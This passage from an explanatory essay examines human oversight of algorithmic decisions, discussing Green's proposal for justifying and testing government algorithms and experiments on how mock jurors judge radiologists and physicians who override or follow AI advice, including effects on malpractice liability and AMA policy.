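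He does not propose to remove people. An agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing. He would ban some uses outright, such as face recognition by police. For other uses, who decides would depend on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people alone should decide. In the mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the algorithm would play a part only if research showed that it helped. The agency would test how people use the algorithm, first with lay people and then with its own staff, and would monitor the staff afterwards. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology.

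Green is right that a general power to override often fails. The bail judges and the first group of car-parts merchants did worse on average than the algorithms they overruled. But people can sometimes check an algorithm without predicting better than it does. The nurse in Henderson needed only to see a catheter and know what it meant, not to recognise sepsis better than the alert did. Green accepts that research may improve oversight, and his tests would allow an agency to keep overrides of this kind.

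His tests may be too strict in another way. He would require evidence both that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that people can oversee it, but a tool can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose officials are right 70% of the time alone and 76% with an algorithm that is right 80% of the time. They are poor overseers because their overrides lower the algorithm's accuracy, but taking it away would lower their own accuracy by 6 percentage points. Where the law rules out full automation, officials using the algorithm are the most accurate option left. Green notes that advice can make people more accurate even though they usually depart from it in the wrong cases.

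Green also offers little evidence that public bodies would oversee algorithms better than officials do, and he concedes that securing real public participation remains an open problem. A council can approve a report it doesn't understand, just as a clerk can approve a score without understanding it. Advance approval also wouldn't have settled what the nurse should do about that patient. It is therefore best to keep both kinds of oversight and apply Green's demand for evidence to each. Article 14 doesn't meet that demand because it doesn't itself require anyone to test whether overrides improve decisions.

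### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

A doctor may not feel free to override an AI, even when the rules permit it, if she expects to lose a lawsuit for doing so. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in NEJM AI, in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. In one hypothetical case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and 73% when the AI had found it.

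In the second case, which involved a missed lung cancer, 79% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer, according to the Axios report *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). Participants who heard how often the AI made mistakes were more lenient. When the AI also missed the bleeding in the brain case, this information reduced the share who sided against the radiologist from a half to a third.

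A patient may sue if a radiologist dismisses a correct warning, but nobody sues when she dismisses a false alarm. Jurors therefore see only the overrides that failed. If 95 of every 100 warnings were false, they would need to know that before they could judge whether dismissing one was careless.

Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether the way a radiologist works affects the verdict. Their paper, *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims*, appeared in Nature Health in March 2026, according to Penn State. The 282 participants considered a radiologist who had missed an abnormality that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found against him if he had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, compared with 53% if he had read it both before and after seeing the result. With groups of similar size, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

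According to AJMC (2026), the study can't predict what happens in real malpractice trials, and nobody knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality. Double reading also takes time. The researchers expect it to make diagnoses more accurate by reducing automation bias, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, but in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues the order of readings had no clear effect on diagnostic quality. Double reading could therefore lower a hospital's legal risk without helping its patients.

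### When the doctor departs from standard care

In these cases, the AI's warning was correct. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) studied treatment advice instead, repeating and extending an American experiment from 2021. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after a doctor gave her either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a different one. An AI had recommended either the dose the doctor gave or the other one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, while American courts usually leave the question to a jury.

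| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | 1,202 US adults | 248 German physicians | 1,358 German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Other dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Other dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for one of the physicians' ratings, evidently a slip for 6.07.)

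Each group rated the doctor higher on average when the AI had agreed with her, whichever dose she gave, though not all of these differences are statistically significant. Every group gave its lowest rating to overriding the AI to depart from standard care. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, the groups judged accepting and rejecting its advice about equally reasonable, so a doctor who overrides an AI to stay with standard care seems to run little extra risk. All the averages were above the midpoint of the scale, and real courts hear far more evidence than a short written case contains.

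### What liability does to overrides

Fear of a lawsuit changes how much evidence a doctor needs before she overrides an AI. Suppose missing a disease does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary follow-up scan. A radiologist who considers only her patients should order the scan when she puts the chance of disease above about 2%. If an AI's warning makes her fear a lawsuit enough to weigh a miss twice as heavily, she will order it above about 1%. She then scans some patients even though she thinks the scan does them more harm than good. Bernstein told Axios that he worries about this kind of defensive medicine.

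Some of that pressure could do good, since the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI's evidence too little weight. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists, and only two said they trusted the tool when it conflicted with their first impression. But fear of a lawsuit discourages well-founded overrides as well as careless ones. It also does little to stop a doctor from accepting an AI's false negative, because jurors were no harsher on radiologists when the AI had missed the abnormality too.

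Liability may also fall on people with little control over the system. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than the companies that sold the AI, the health systems that adopted it or the regulators. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, instead backs a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. In November 2026 the AMA also resolved to seek laws protecting physicians who decline to follow an AI's recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

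Such a law would make it legally safer for a doctor to act on information the AI lacks. Depending on its wording, it might also protect a doctor who dismissed a correct warning without looking at the scan. A narrower law could protect only doctors who recorded a reason at the time, a requirement that improved overrides in Goodwin's forecasting experiment. The AMA also wants AI companies to disclose how well their products perform. Disclosure would give jurors the error rates that made them more lenient in the experiments, and give doctors a better basis for deciding when to override.
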